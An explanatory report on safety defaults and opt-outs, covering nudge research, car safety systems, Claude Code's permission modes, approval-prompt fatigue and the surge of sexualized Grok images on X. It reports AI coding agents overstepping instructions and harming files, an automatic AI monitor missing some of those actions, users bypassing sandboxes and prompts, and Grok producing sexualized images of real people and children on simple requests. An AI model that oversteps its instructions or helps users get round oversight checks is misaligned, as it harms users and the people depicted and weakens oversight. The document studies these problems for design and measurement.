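Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) thought publication bias was severe. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, they reanalysed the data by combining several models of how bias arises, giving most weight to those that predict the data best. This reduced the average effect from 0.43 to 0.04.

Maier and colleagues split the nudges into three categories, and their result is less bleak for the one that contains defaults. For nudges that inform people and those that help them carry out their intentions, the evidence pointed against any average effect. Defaults belong to the third category, "structure", along with other changes to how options are arranged. The average effect for this category fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from zero to 0.43, and the data fitted "no average effect" about as well as "some effect". When Maier and colleagues used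 only the most precise result from each study, the estimate rose to 0.23 and the evidence favoured an effect by about three to one. They did not estimate the effect of defaults separately.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections to the same data and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08. But they made an exception for defaults to the warning in their title, because of the work of Jachimowicz and colleagues.

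The exception therefore depends heavily on whether that earlier meta-analysis was inflated. Jachimowicz and colleagues had checked for bias and found, if anything, signs that their average was too low. One test suggested that studies with large effects were missing, and adding estimates for them raised the average to 0.80. They advised caution because a second test, which found no imbalance, is unreliable when results vary this much.

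Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) point out in *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on their statistics blog, that large default effects might go unpublished because everyone already knows that defaults work, so researchers may not bother to study them. They also object to both sides' averages. The largest food effect in the data, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served portions 50% larger and found that people ate more. Averaging that effect with the effect of rearranging a menu produces a number that predicts neither. Maier and colleagues estimate that financial nudges have zero effect, with no variation, which would mean that a default in car insurance has no effect. Joe and colleagues find this implausible.

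Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) attributes the near-zero averages to the correction models' assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their mean. Since 91 per cent of the observed effects are positive, a symmetric spread around zero would mean that many failures went unpublished. The same data could occur without many unpublished failures if most nudges do very little and a few do a lot. The data alone cannot show which explanation is true.

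More recent evidence does not show that nudges work in general. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. After correction, the synthesis found no average effect distinguishable from zero and no reliable way to predict where nudges succeed. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion for one field. Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review found an average effect of d = 0.23 in studies with plans registered in advance, which makes it harder to hide or manipulate a result.

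The evidence is stronger for defaults than for reminders or labels, because the pension and organ donation studies both found that defaults shifted people's choices by around 40 points. But no one has confirmed the 27-point average for defaults alone with a correction as strict as Maier and colleagues'. A designer would do better to treat that average as the optimistic end of a forecast than as the middle.

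### Protections that people find annoying

A safety feature that keeps interrupting people is harder to forget than a pension deduction. The best counts of how many users leave a protection on come from cars, because researchers can check the dashboard instead of asking the owner.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, checked 938 vehicles from nine makers when their owners brought them in for servicing. Front crash prevention was on in 93 per cent of them, but lane departure warning was on in only 51 per cent, according to The Day's *Drivers often turn off lane departure systems out of irritation* (2017). The gap was even wider in an earlier check of 184 Hondas, where all but one had forward collision warning on but only a third had the lane system on.

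The same people owned cars with both features, so a general dislike of safety technology cannot explain the difference. According to IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, lane alerts can go off fairly often when there is no danger, and beeps seem to annoy people more than a vibrating seat or wheel. Drivers could also turn off most of the lane systems by pressing a button. Turning off the Volvo XC90's system took several steps in a menu, and 86 per cent of those cars had it on. The extra steps may be only part of the reason, since Volvo's system steers the car back into its lane, and drivers were more likely to leave such systems on than ones that only warn.

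When IIHS repeated the count eight years later on nearly 2,400 vehicles, lane systems were on in 87 per cent, according to its *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*. Front crash prevention was on in 94 per cent, almost unchanged, according to Carrier Management. Aimee Cox, who led the newer study, said in Autobody News' *More Drivers Embracing ADAS Features Like Lane Departure Prevention, Speed Alerts* that new designs were "a little harder to turn off and a lot less annoying". Because makers changed both at once, we can't tell from the counts how much each mattered. The speed alerts in the same study suggest that annoyance matters a good deal. Visual alerts were on in 70 per cent of vehicles and audible ones in 14 per cent, although we can't tell from such a count how many were on when the cars left the factory.

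Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, counted only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car. A driver who switched a system off in a moment of irritation could therefore leave it off for years. A filter that turns back on with each new conversation, like Copilot Chat's, should leave more people protected at any given time.

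If a filter stays off once a user switches it off, frequent false alarms can leave few users protected. Suppose each needless block carries a 1 per cent chance that the user switches the filter off. After n needless blocks, the share of users who still have it on is 0.99ⁿ. A user who meets one needless block a month has an 11 per cent chance of switching the filter off within a year. For a user who meets one every working day, about 250 a year, the chance is 92 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, but the comparison shows how most people in an accounts department, where needless blocks are rare, can keep a filter on when most people in a newsroom switch it off.

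Locking a protection does not remove this pressure when people have physical control of the equipment. In a 2006 survey by the German accident insurers, safety specialists estimated that workers bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, some permanently and some for particular jobs. The makers had not supplied an off switch, but operators have a daily reason to defeat a guard that slows down every piece of work, and they have the tools to do it.

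In April 2025 Meta reported that 97 per cent of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions on their Teen Accounts, which limit who can contact them and what they see. Users of that age need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so the figure is not a reliable guide to how many people would keep a protection they could turn off themselves. It also leaves out teenagers who avoided the restrictions by giving a false age.

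### Users who want what the filter blocks

Drivers who silence a lane alert mostly want quiet and don't object to staying in lane, whereas people who misuse an AI product want what its protection prevents. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a review of research on self-control, reports that a nudge's effect depends on whether the person already wanted the option it favours, not on whether they are told about the nudge. A maker can therefore explain why a filter is on without weakening it, but should expect it to work much less well on people who came to the product for what it blocks.

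Research on cheating suggests that a default may still restrain some users. In a 2015 study, Nina Mazar and Scott Hawkins found that people who could gain from a false answer cheated less when they had to replace a true answer already in place. Overwriting a correct answer is plainly a lie, and is harder to excuse as an oversight than leaving a convenient error alone.

Switching off a content filter to write something vile is somewhat similar, because the user has to take a step he would find hard to explain away. But small lies in an experiment are poor evidence of how a fraudster who has already decided to break the law would behave.

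### A model of a million users

A simple model shows how these differences between users affect the result. Every input is invented.

A chatbot has 1,000,000 users and a safety filter that they can switch off. Of these users, 10,000 are opportunistic misusers, and 5 per cent of them switch the filter off. Another 500 are determined misusers, and 80 per cent of them switch it off. The filter stops 90 per cent of the misusers who leave it on. Without it, all 10,500 misusers would succeed.

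If s is the share that the filter stops while it is on, and o is the share of a group that opts out, then the share of that group that succeeds is

1 − s(1 − o).

The share of opportunistic misusers who still succeed is 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145, or 1,450 people. For determined misusers it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82, or 410 people. The total number of successful misusers falls from 10,500 to 1,860, a drop of 82 per cent. The proportion of them who are determined rises from about 5 per cent to 22 per cent.

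Only the opt-out rate among opportunistic misusers varies in the table. The two higher rates, 13 and 49 per cent, match the shares of cars with lane systems turned off in the newer and older IIHS counts.

| Opportunistic misusers who opt out | Misusers who succeed | Fall from 10,500 | Determined share of those who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,500 | 86% | 27% |
| 5% | 1,860 | 82% | 22% |
| 13% | 2,580 | 75% | 16% |
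| 49% | 5,820 | 45% | 7% |

The opt-out rate among determined misusers hardly affects a simple count of successful misusers, because only 500 are determined. If all 500 switched the filter off, the count would rise from 1,860 to 1,950.

Determined misusers matter a great deal when harm is measured as well as the number of misusers. Suppose that each determined misuser who succeeds does 100 times as much damage as an opportunistic one. If one opportunistic misuse counts as one unit of harm, the total without the filter is 10,000 + 50,000 = 60,000. With the filter on by default, it is 1,450 + 41,000 = 42,450. The default therefore reduces the number of successful misusers by 82 per cent but the harm by only 29 per cent. Locking the filter on would reduce harm by 90 per cent, on the generous assumptions that it stopped determined people as reliably as everyone else and that none of them moved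 to another product.

The model also includes only one attempt per misuser. If people who leave the filter on try five times, and each try has an independent 10 per cent chance of getting through, 41 per cent of them succeed at least once. With the original opt-out rates, the number of successful misusers then falls by 54 per cent instead of 82 per cent. Opportunistic users may well give up after one refusal, but a maker should check this before relying on it.

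A maker can learn almost nothing about any of this from a product's overall opt-out rate. Suppose that 3 per cent of the 989,500 ordinary users also switch the filter off. With the original inputs, 30,585 people opt out, of whom only 900 are misusers, and the maker can report that 97 per cent of users keep the filter on. If all 10,500 misusers switched it off, the filter would prevent no misuse, but the maker could still report 96 per cent. The useful figure is the opt-out rate among people who have tried to misuse the product. A maker can estimate it by taking accounts whose requests the filter blocked for clear misuse and counting how many switched the filter off soon afterwards.

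## Designing the switch: effort, warnings and acknowledgement

A maker can influence how many users turn off a protection by choosing the switch's wording, how many steps it takes and how long the change lasts. These choices also determine what record exists if something goes wrong. Some of the most detailed data come from Claude Code, where Anthropic has counted how people answer approval prompts and how many find a way to stop seeing them.

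### Claude Code's manual, auto and bypass modes

A permission mode sets what Claude Code may do without asking. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes several, of which three matter most here.

| Mode | Who checks an action before it runs | How a user gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user, who approves most file edits, commands and network access | By selecting it |
| Auto | A second AI model, which blocks actions that go beyond the request or look dangerous | It is the default for interactive sessions in current versions |
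| Bypass | Nobody, though a few drastic deletions normally still need approval | By enabling it at launch and accepting a warning the first time |

Anthropic recommends using bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container that separates the agent from the rest of the computer. Administrators can block the mode for a whole organization.

### How much people catch

Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not prove that they are careless, because if one command in 500 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.8 per cent. Anthropic also found that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude shows them before it starts a task, but they may only want changes to those plans rather than have spotted a danger.

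A better test of permission prompts is to plant a dangerous command in one and see who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text, although approving it did nothing harmful. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). Testers stopped about 17 per cent early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check did equally well throughout.

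The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code or data at stake, and they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. Developers working on their own files would probably catch more. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an earlier laboratory study in which people saw a browser warning while logging in to a bank. Of those using their own passwords, 36 per cent ignored it, compared with 53 per cent of all participants, some of whom were playing a role with fake passwords. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was arguing for a change to its own product. Still, the testers would have had to catch more than six times as many commands to match the automatic check.

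Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of these, 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own modes and may have used them for different work.

The automatic check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic says auto mode is not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action.

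People do much better in some other experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people with no software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading the user's private messages, went beyond what she had requested. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 60 per cent of those seven. The plain-language descriptions must have helped, but it may also have helped that more than a third of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single bad command among dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to what people face with real approval prompts.

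### From too many prompts to none

When prompts become tiresome, people look for a way to stop them. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows nearly everything. 62 per cent of users had either tried bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of those sessions may have run in containers, as Anthropic advises, but a user who turns off the prompts on her own machine also loses the useful ones.

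*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and found a similar pattern with sandboxes, which restrict the files that an agent's commands can reach. Sandboxes sometimes block legitimate work, such as running a project's tests, and the tool then offers to run the command again outside the sandbox. Repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox. The reports cannot show how often this happens, because people mostly report what went wrong. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the harm was unrecoverable.

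A stricter protection can stop fewer dangerous actions if more users switch it off. Suppose a system with many prompts catches 60 per cent of dangerous actions when it is on, but half of its users switch it off. It then catches 30 per cent overall. A lighter check that catches 50 per cent when it is on, and that one user in ten switches off, catches 45 per cent overall.

Anthropic made this kind of trade on 14 August 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it, although some saw a one-time question about switching. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except for organizations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules. Whether the change adds protection depends on how people worked before, because it adds a check for those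 who leave bypass mode but may remove a better one for those who used to read every permission prompt. Gusto, a payroll company, told Anthropic that it adopted auto mode because tired engineers were starting to bypass permissions entirely.

Tools can also ask for approval less often in other ways. Anthropic reports that letting commands run unprompted inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84 per cent, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Some tools ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents using it succeeded as often as they did without it and interrupted the user less. This works for edits and deletions, but it cannot undo a sent email or a leaked password.

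### Wording

Browser makers have tested the wording of warnings on millions of people. When a browser cannot confirm that a connection to a website is private, it shows an SSL warning, and the user either turns back or clicks through. The cause is sometimes an attacker listening in, but often it is a badly set up website.

In 2014, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tested a redesign of Chrome's warning in *Improving SSL Warnings*. With the old text and layout, people turned back 31 per cent of the time. Replacing the technical text with a short, plain sentence raised this to only 32 per cent. But when the same sentence appeared in a new layout, with a bright blue button for turning back and the option to proceed hidden behind a link marked "Advanced", 58 per cent turned back. After Google released the new version to all Chrome users, the share who turned back rose from 37 to 62 per cent, and it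 had barely changed four months later.

Most people still did not understand the warning. Felt and colleagues surveyed people on what might happen if someone ignored it while checking email, and offered two answers. With the new text, 49 per cent chose correctly, up from 38 per cent with the old, but guessing would have scored 50 per cent. A prominent safe button works well for a maker that wants fewer people to take a risk, but a click on this warning is poor evidence that users knowingly accepted the risk.

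An approval prompt for an AI agent can also be hard to judge because the displayed action can look harmless on its own. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

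Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge requests like this, half of which were unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
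| The same facts, with the consequence stated in a sentence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 volunteers per version, the data are also consistent with no benefit over the log. The better prompts took more time, and reviewers refused slightly more legitimate requests with them. Detailed prompts are practical only if there are few of them, because a developer who sees 50 a day would spend about 28 minutes on the most informative version, compared with 14 on the shortest.

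The prompt's wording also affects what a record can prove. A log entry showing that someone clicked "Allow" beside a bare file name is weak evidence of what he knew. If the prompt stated that the file contained the full invoices, and the maker kept a copy of that text, the record shows at least that he was shown this information.

### The number of steps and a typed reason

In 2013, Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked through fewer than 10 per cent of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and fake websites. They clicked through 33 per cent of SSL warnings in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome.

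Akhawe and Felt doubted that extra clicks explained why fewer people continued past the SSL warning in Firefox, which required three clicks, than in Chrome, which required one. For warnings about malicious software and fake websites, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, yet Chrome's users were no less likely to continue. And of the Firefox users who made the first two clicks on an SSL warning, 84 per cent also made the third. Felt and colleagues later estimated that extra steps made between 2 and 15 per cent more people turn back, depending on how complicated each step was.

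Extra steps therefore deter a few undecided people but hardly anyone who has made up their mind. The burden on legitimate users depends on how often they have to repeat the steps. Three clicks once a year are negligible, but users who face them before every command have a reason to turn the whole system off. Requiring several steps helps to show that an opt-out wasn't accidental, but not that the user read the dialogs. Chrome users opened the "Help me understand" explanation on 1.6 per cent of SSL warnings, so few users are likely to see important facts that a maker puts behind a link.

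A maker can also require the user to type a reason. None of these experiments tested this requirement, so its effect on behaviour is uncertain. People who have to give a reason every day will probably start pasting in the same phrase. Typing one takes an honest user perhaps twenty seconds, and a lawyer or doctor may have to reveal something confidential to explain the work.

A typed reason can be better evidence than any number of clicks because it is in the user's own words. If an employee enters "witness summary, assault case" and then generates a degrading story about a colleague, the record contains a dated lie about his purpose. Anthropic uses something similar in auto mode. When the automatic check blocks an action, the user can often permit it in the conversation, but has to name the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, if Claude tries to overwrite the shared history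 of a project, the user has to say which branch she means, because a general remark that overwriting is allowed is not enough. The record then shows that she knew which part of the project was at risk.

### A second person's approval

Requiring a colleague or manager to approve an opt-out delays the user, and the delay may last until morning if the approver has gone home. But the record then shows that someone with authority knew about the change and allowed it. The approver may also share the blame if the change leads to harm.

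The approver can become just as tired as the user. If each caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and they judged independently, together they would catch about 25 per cent. The real figure is likely to be lower, because each may assume that the other is paying attention.

Adding the testers' review to the automatic check would have achieved even less in Anthropic's experiment, raising the number of commands caught from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. A second person is more useful for a rare, important decision, such as whether a developer may use bypass mode on a machine that holds client data. The approver can ask why the developer needs it and suggest a safer way to do the job.

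Some systems let the approver do more than say yes or no. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents that hands control to a person, who can change the details of a proposed action or add information before it runs. Correcting a detail such as a recipient's address requires the person to at least look at it. The document also notes that major agent platforms have converged on requiring an explicit, recorded decision before an agent continues, but that approval fatigue is already weakening this approach.

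### Scope, expiry and automatic reset

An opt-out can cover one action, one type of action or everything. In auto mode, Claude Code offers a choice of scope the first time it tries to read a file outside the user's project. The user can allow such reads from now on, allow this one, refuse this one or block all of them. A narrow permission means she will be asked again later, but it shows exactly what she agreed to. A broad permission, such as one to run any Python program, is weaker evidence of what she agreed to, because she may have granted it just to stop the questions.

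Tools can also infer too much from past answers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. They advise makers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve requests out of fatigue or under time pressure. On this reasoning, a tool that offers "don't ask again" after twenty quick approvals does so when the user is least likely to think about it.

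Letting people set rules in advance worked badly in Yan's experiment. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most of the decisions until later. They saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 for people who had to approve every action, but blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 60 per cent. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead.

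Yan's result suggests that showing people fewer prompts does not necessarily make them read carefully. Writing the rules may have made participants feel that they had already dealt with the danger, although the experiment did not test this. Yan also added people to the rules group later without assigning them at random, so the groups may have differed. All the groups reported feeling in control, including the one that blocked the least.

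Expiry limits how long a protection stays off. Suppose a developer needs bypass mode for two hours on one day each month, or 24 hours a year. If she turns it on permanently, she works without checks for all of her roughly 2,000 working hours a year. If it expires after eight hours, she works without checks for only 96 hours, and renewing it twelve times a year takes little effort. Each renewal also records when she decided she still needed it. A permanent setting might date from a project that ended years ago, or from an employee who has since left.

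Designers must also decide what happens when a user doesn't answer a prompt. In current terminal sessions, if Claude tries to delete something as important as the user's home folder and the prompt goes unanswered for two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion. A user who is away has not agreed to the deletion, and the session can continue with other work after the refusal.

An automatic reset turns a protection back on at a natural break, as Copilot Chat does with each new conversation. This protects people who forget to do so themselves and keeps an opt-out meant for one task from carrying over to the next. But resetting too often can make opting out a habit. In 2013, Firefox remembered users' exceptions for particular websites, while Chrome warned them again on every visit. Akhawe and Felt suspected that the repetition made Chrome's users pay less attention to each warning. An investigator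 who opts out once a week will hardly mind a reset after every conversation, but one who starts thirty conversations a day will soon turn the protection off without thinking.

### Promises and acknowledgements

Besides leaving a record, an acknowledgement might make people behave better if signing it reminds them of their responsibilities. In 2012 Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people were more honest when they signed a declaration at the top of a form, before filling it in, than when they signed at the bottom. Several organizations adopted the idea, which costs nothing.

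In 2020 Ariella Kristal and colleagues, including all the original researchers, reported six new studies with more than 5,000 participants, none of which found that signing first made people more honest. One study closely repeated an original experiment with about twelve times as many people. The journal retracted the 2012 paper in 2021, after other researchers found strong signs that someone had fabricated the data in its field experiment on car insurance. A maker therefore has no good reason to expect that moving an "I accept" box to the start of a process will improve behaviour.

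The content of an oath may matter more than where people sign it. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who played a game in which they could earn more by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths increased the tax that people paid by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points compared with no oath, and the best one nearly halved evasion. The other eleven made no clear difference. Zickfeld and colleagues also asked experts and members of the public to predict which oaths would work best, and neither group could, so a maker who wants to use an oath should test several versions.

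Claude Code's one-time bypass warning asks users to accept responsibility, but not to promise how they will behave. Participants in Zickfeld's game took an oath just before deciding whether to cheat or pay, whereas a developer starting a bypass session may have accepted the warning a year earlier. An organization can also set the saved acceptance directly in its configuration, so the saved value alone does not prove that a particular person saw the warning.

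A vague switch may make people feel less guilty about misuse. Nils Köbis and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) ran experiments in which people reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. When participants made the reports themselves, about 95 per cent were honest. Others delegated the reporting to a machine. When they had to give it explicit rules for what to report for each number, about three-quarters were honest. When they only set a dial somewhere between accuracy and profit, which let them get false reports without explicitly asking for them, more than four-fifths cheated to some degree.

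The experiments were about giving orders to a machine, not switching off safeguards, but they suggest that makers should be wary of controls labelled "maximum autonomy" or "fewer restrictions". Such labels let users obtain something harmful while telling themselves they only wanted better results. A switch marked "allow sexual content about real people" would remove that excuse. The explicit label barely inconveniences honest users, and it makes it harder for anyone to claim later that they misunderstood what they had turned on.

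### Telling a considered choice from a click

One way to detect thoughtless approval is to check whether people's answers change with the content of the prompt. Chrome's 2013 warning named the fault, and users clicked through 57 per cent of warnings about expired security certificates but 82 per cent of those about certificates from an unknown issuer. Firefox listed the faults in its final dialog, and users confirmed between 78 and 88 per cent of the time for every type of fault. Akhawe and Felt concluded that Firefox's users were ignoring that part of the dialog. Even so, users cancelled in about 15 per cent of cases, so some were still thinking about whether to go on.

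By this test, Claude Code's permission prompts mostly produce clicks rather than considered choices, at least late in a session, when 95 per cent of testers approved a plainly dangerous command. "Don't ask again" and a saved acceptance are weaker still, because the user makes no further decision after the first click. People are more likely to make a considered choice when the question is rare, states a specific consequence and covers only the task at hand. The evidence for these features comes from separate experiments, and no study here has tested them together.

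The firm that runs a coding agent on its clients' data could combine them as follows. An automatic check screens routine commands. The agent asks a person only before it deletes client records, and the prompt shows the client's name and whether a backup exists. Developers can use bypass mode in a container that holds no client data after typing why they need it, and the mode expires at the end of the day. If the container has to hold client data, a team leader must also approve.

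If each developer used to answer 60 short prompts a day at 16 seconds each, replacing them with two detailed prompts at 33 seconds each cuts the daily time from 16 minutes to about one. The firm can use a little of the saved time to check whether people read the detailed prompts, by occasionally planting a harmless test request that anyone paying attention would refuse. If most staff approve it, the prompts are not protecting the clients, regardless of how many acknowledgements the firm has on file.

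## Measuring whether misuse falls

Suppose a chatbot's maker turns on a harassment filter by default, and the filter blocks 40,000 requests in its first month. That number alone does not show that harassment fell. Some users may have reworded their requests to get past the filter, others may have switched to another chatbot, and nobody counted the harassing messages the chatbot wrote in the month before.

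A sound test starts with a definition of misuse that two reviewers would apply the same way. "Harmful content" is too vague, but reviewers can count messages that mock or threaten a named private person. The definition should also exclude legitimate use. Bell (2026) reported in *The most popular Grok feature is, apparently, exactly what you think* that not-safe-for-work uses made up "well over half" of the traffic of Grok, xAI's chatbot. Adults making pictures of invented people could account for much of that traffic, and a company that counted them as misusers would learn little about abuse.

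A separate classifier or human reviewers have to judge conversations with and without the filter by the same standard. If the maker counts only the harassment that the filter detects and blocks, it treats every message the filter misses as harmless, and misuse seems to disappear as soon as the filter is turned on.

The maker also needs a comparison group, which a staged rollout provides. For example, the maker can give a random half of accounts the new default in March and the other half in April, and compare the two halves during March. School holidays, news stories and new model versions affect both halves equally.

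The share of images that are abusive can mislead without a count. If a tool makes 1,000 abusive images out of 10,000 in one month and 2,000 out of 100,000 in the next, the abusive share falls from 10 to 2 per cent while the number of abusive images doubles. A fall in the count may also mean only that the misuse has moved, so the maker has to look for the same people on its other products, under new accounts or using different words.

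Companies hold the logs and often release changes in stages, so many could run such a test with little extra work. Publishing the result is riskier, because the comparison group includes victims whom releasing the change earlier might have protected, and details of what still gets through would help people misuse the product. A count of abusive images could also help plaintiffs, such as the two attorneys general who sued Musk's companies (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

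Outsiders struggle to get the data. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) requested data from X, the social network that carries Grok. X refused, and they then collected public posts through ten accounts of their own. Musk had earlier sued a research group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

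### Grok's fourteenfold increase

On X, a user can reply to someone's photo, ask Grok's public account to change it, and see the altered picture in the same thread. Fontana and colleagues point out that making and spreading a fake sexual image of a real person used to take four steps (finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private and posting it somewhere else), whereas on X it took one public request.

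In December 2025 a new feature let users edit any image on X with one click. Conger, Freedman and Thompson of The New York Times found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days to 30 December and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), simple and direct requests were enough, so users did not have to trick Grok.

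Grok's image editing became better known at the same time as it became easier to use. On 31 December Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had made, and Conger and colleagues date the surge in interest to that day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) dates it to 29 December, shortly after Musk announced the one-click feature. Every altered picture also showed other users what Grok could do. No one can say how much of the increase would have happened with the new button but no publicity.

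A researcher who tracked only the share of images that were sexualized would have missed most of the surge. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. That share was already too high to double, while the number of images grew fourteenfold.

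### Why the estimates differ

Conger and colleagues estimated that at least 41 per cent of the images, about 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate put the sexualized share at 65 per cent, or about 3 million images.

The lower figure, 41 per cent, covers only women. The reporters ran 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January through two AI models, one to find images containing women and another to classify those as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. The Center drew 20,000 images at random from the 4.6 million that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It counted men, women and children, and its definition of a sexual image included any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. A picture like Musk's would therefore count towards the Center's 65 per cent but not the reporters' 41 per cent.

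Sampling error explains almost none of the gap, because a random sample of 20,000 estimates a share of 65 per cent to within about 0.7 percentage points. It matters more for the rarest and most serious category, sexualized images of children. The Center found 101 of these in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. With so few cases, the true total could plausibly be from 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

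Neither estimate measures how many of the images were non-consensual. The Center did not have the prompts or the original photos, so it could not tell whether a woman had asked for the edit herself or was already wearing a swimsuit.

Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported that Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over one day in early January. According to Fortune (2026), these made up 85 per cent of Grok's images, which implies a total of about 7,900 an hour. The New York Times total implies an average of about 20,000 an hour. Oh may have measured a quieter day or captured only some of the posts. Because careful counts of the same account can differ this much, a before-and-after comparison is worth making only if the same people counted in the same way both times.

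### What happened after the restrictions

On 8 or 9 January (sources differ), X limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced a block on editing real people into revealing clothing. The table shows which counts are available from before and after these changes.

| Who counted | What they counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Share of images with people in minimal attire | 53%, 25 December to 1 January | Under 10%, 13–14 January |
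| Oh | Sexualized images an hour | 6,700 | About 1,500, under the paywall |
| Oh | Sexualized share of public images | 85% | About 60%, under the paywall |
| Conger and colleagues | Share that were sexualized images of women | At least 41% | No matching count |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | Share that were sexualized images of anyone | 65% | No matching count |
| Fontana and colleagues | Share of image conversations where Grok met a request to sexualize a real person | No matching count | About 3%, 19 February to 27 March |

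Oh's later figures come from a news summary, The Gentle Light's *X restricts Grok image generation to paid users after backlash*, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the hourly number of sexualized images fell by 78 per cent under the paywall, but their share of Grok's output fell by only 25 percentage points. Sexualized images had outnumbered all others by almost six to one, so they were still the majority after the fall.

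The figures from Oh and AI Forensics cannot show whether paying made anyone more careful. A fall of 78 per cent is what one would expect if non-payers had stopped and subscribers had carried on as before. AI Forensics found that verified users, who are mostly subscribers, made 22 per cent of Grok's images before the paywall and virtually all of them afterwards, and 22 per cent of 6,700 is about 1,470, close to the 1,500 that Oh counted. But the match may be a coincidence, because if non-payers had simply stopped, harmless images should probably have fallen steeply too. Oh's figures imply that they fell by only about 15 per cent, from roughly 1,200 an hour to 1,000. Some people probably also subscribed to keep using the tool, and Tech Brew (2026) reported that users found simple ways around the paywall within hours.

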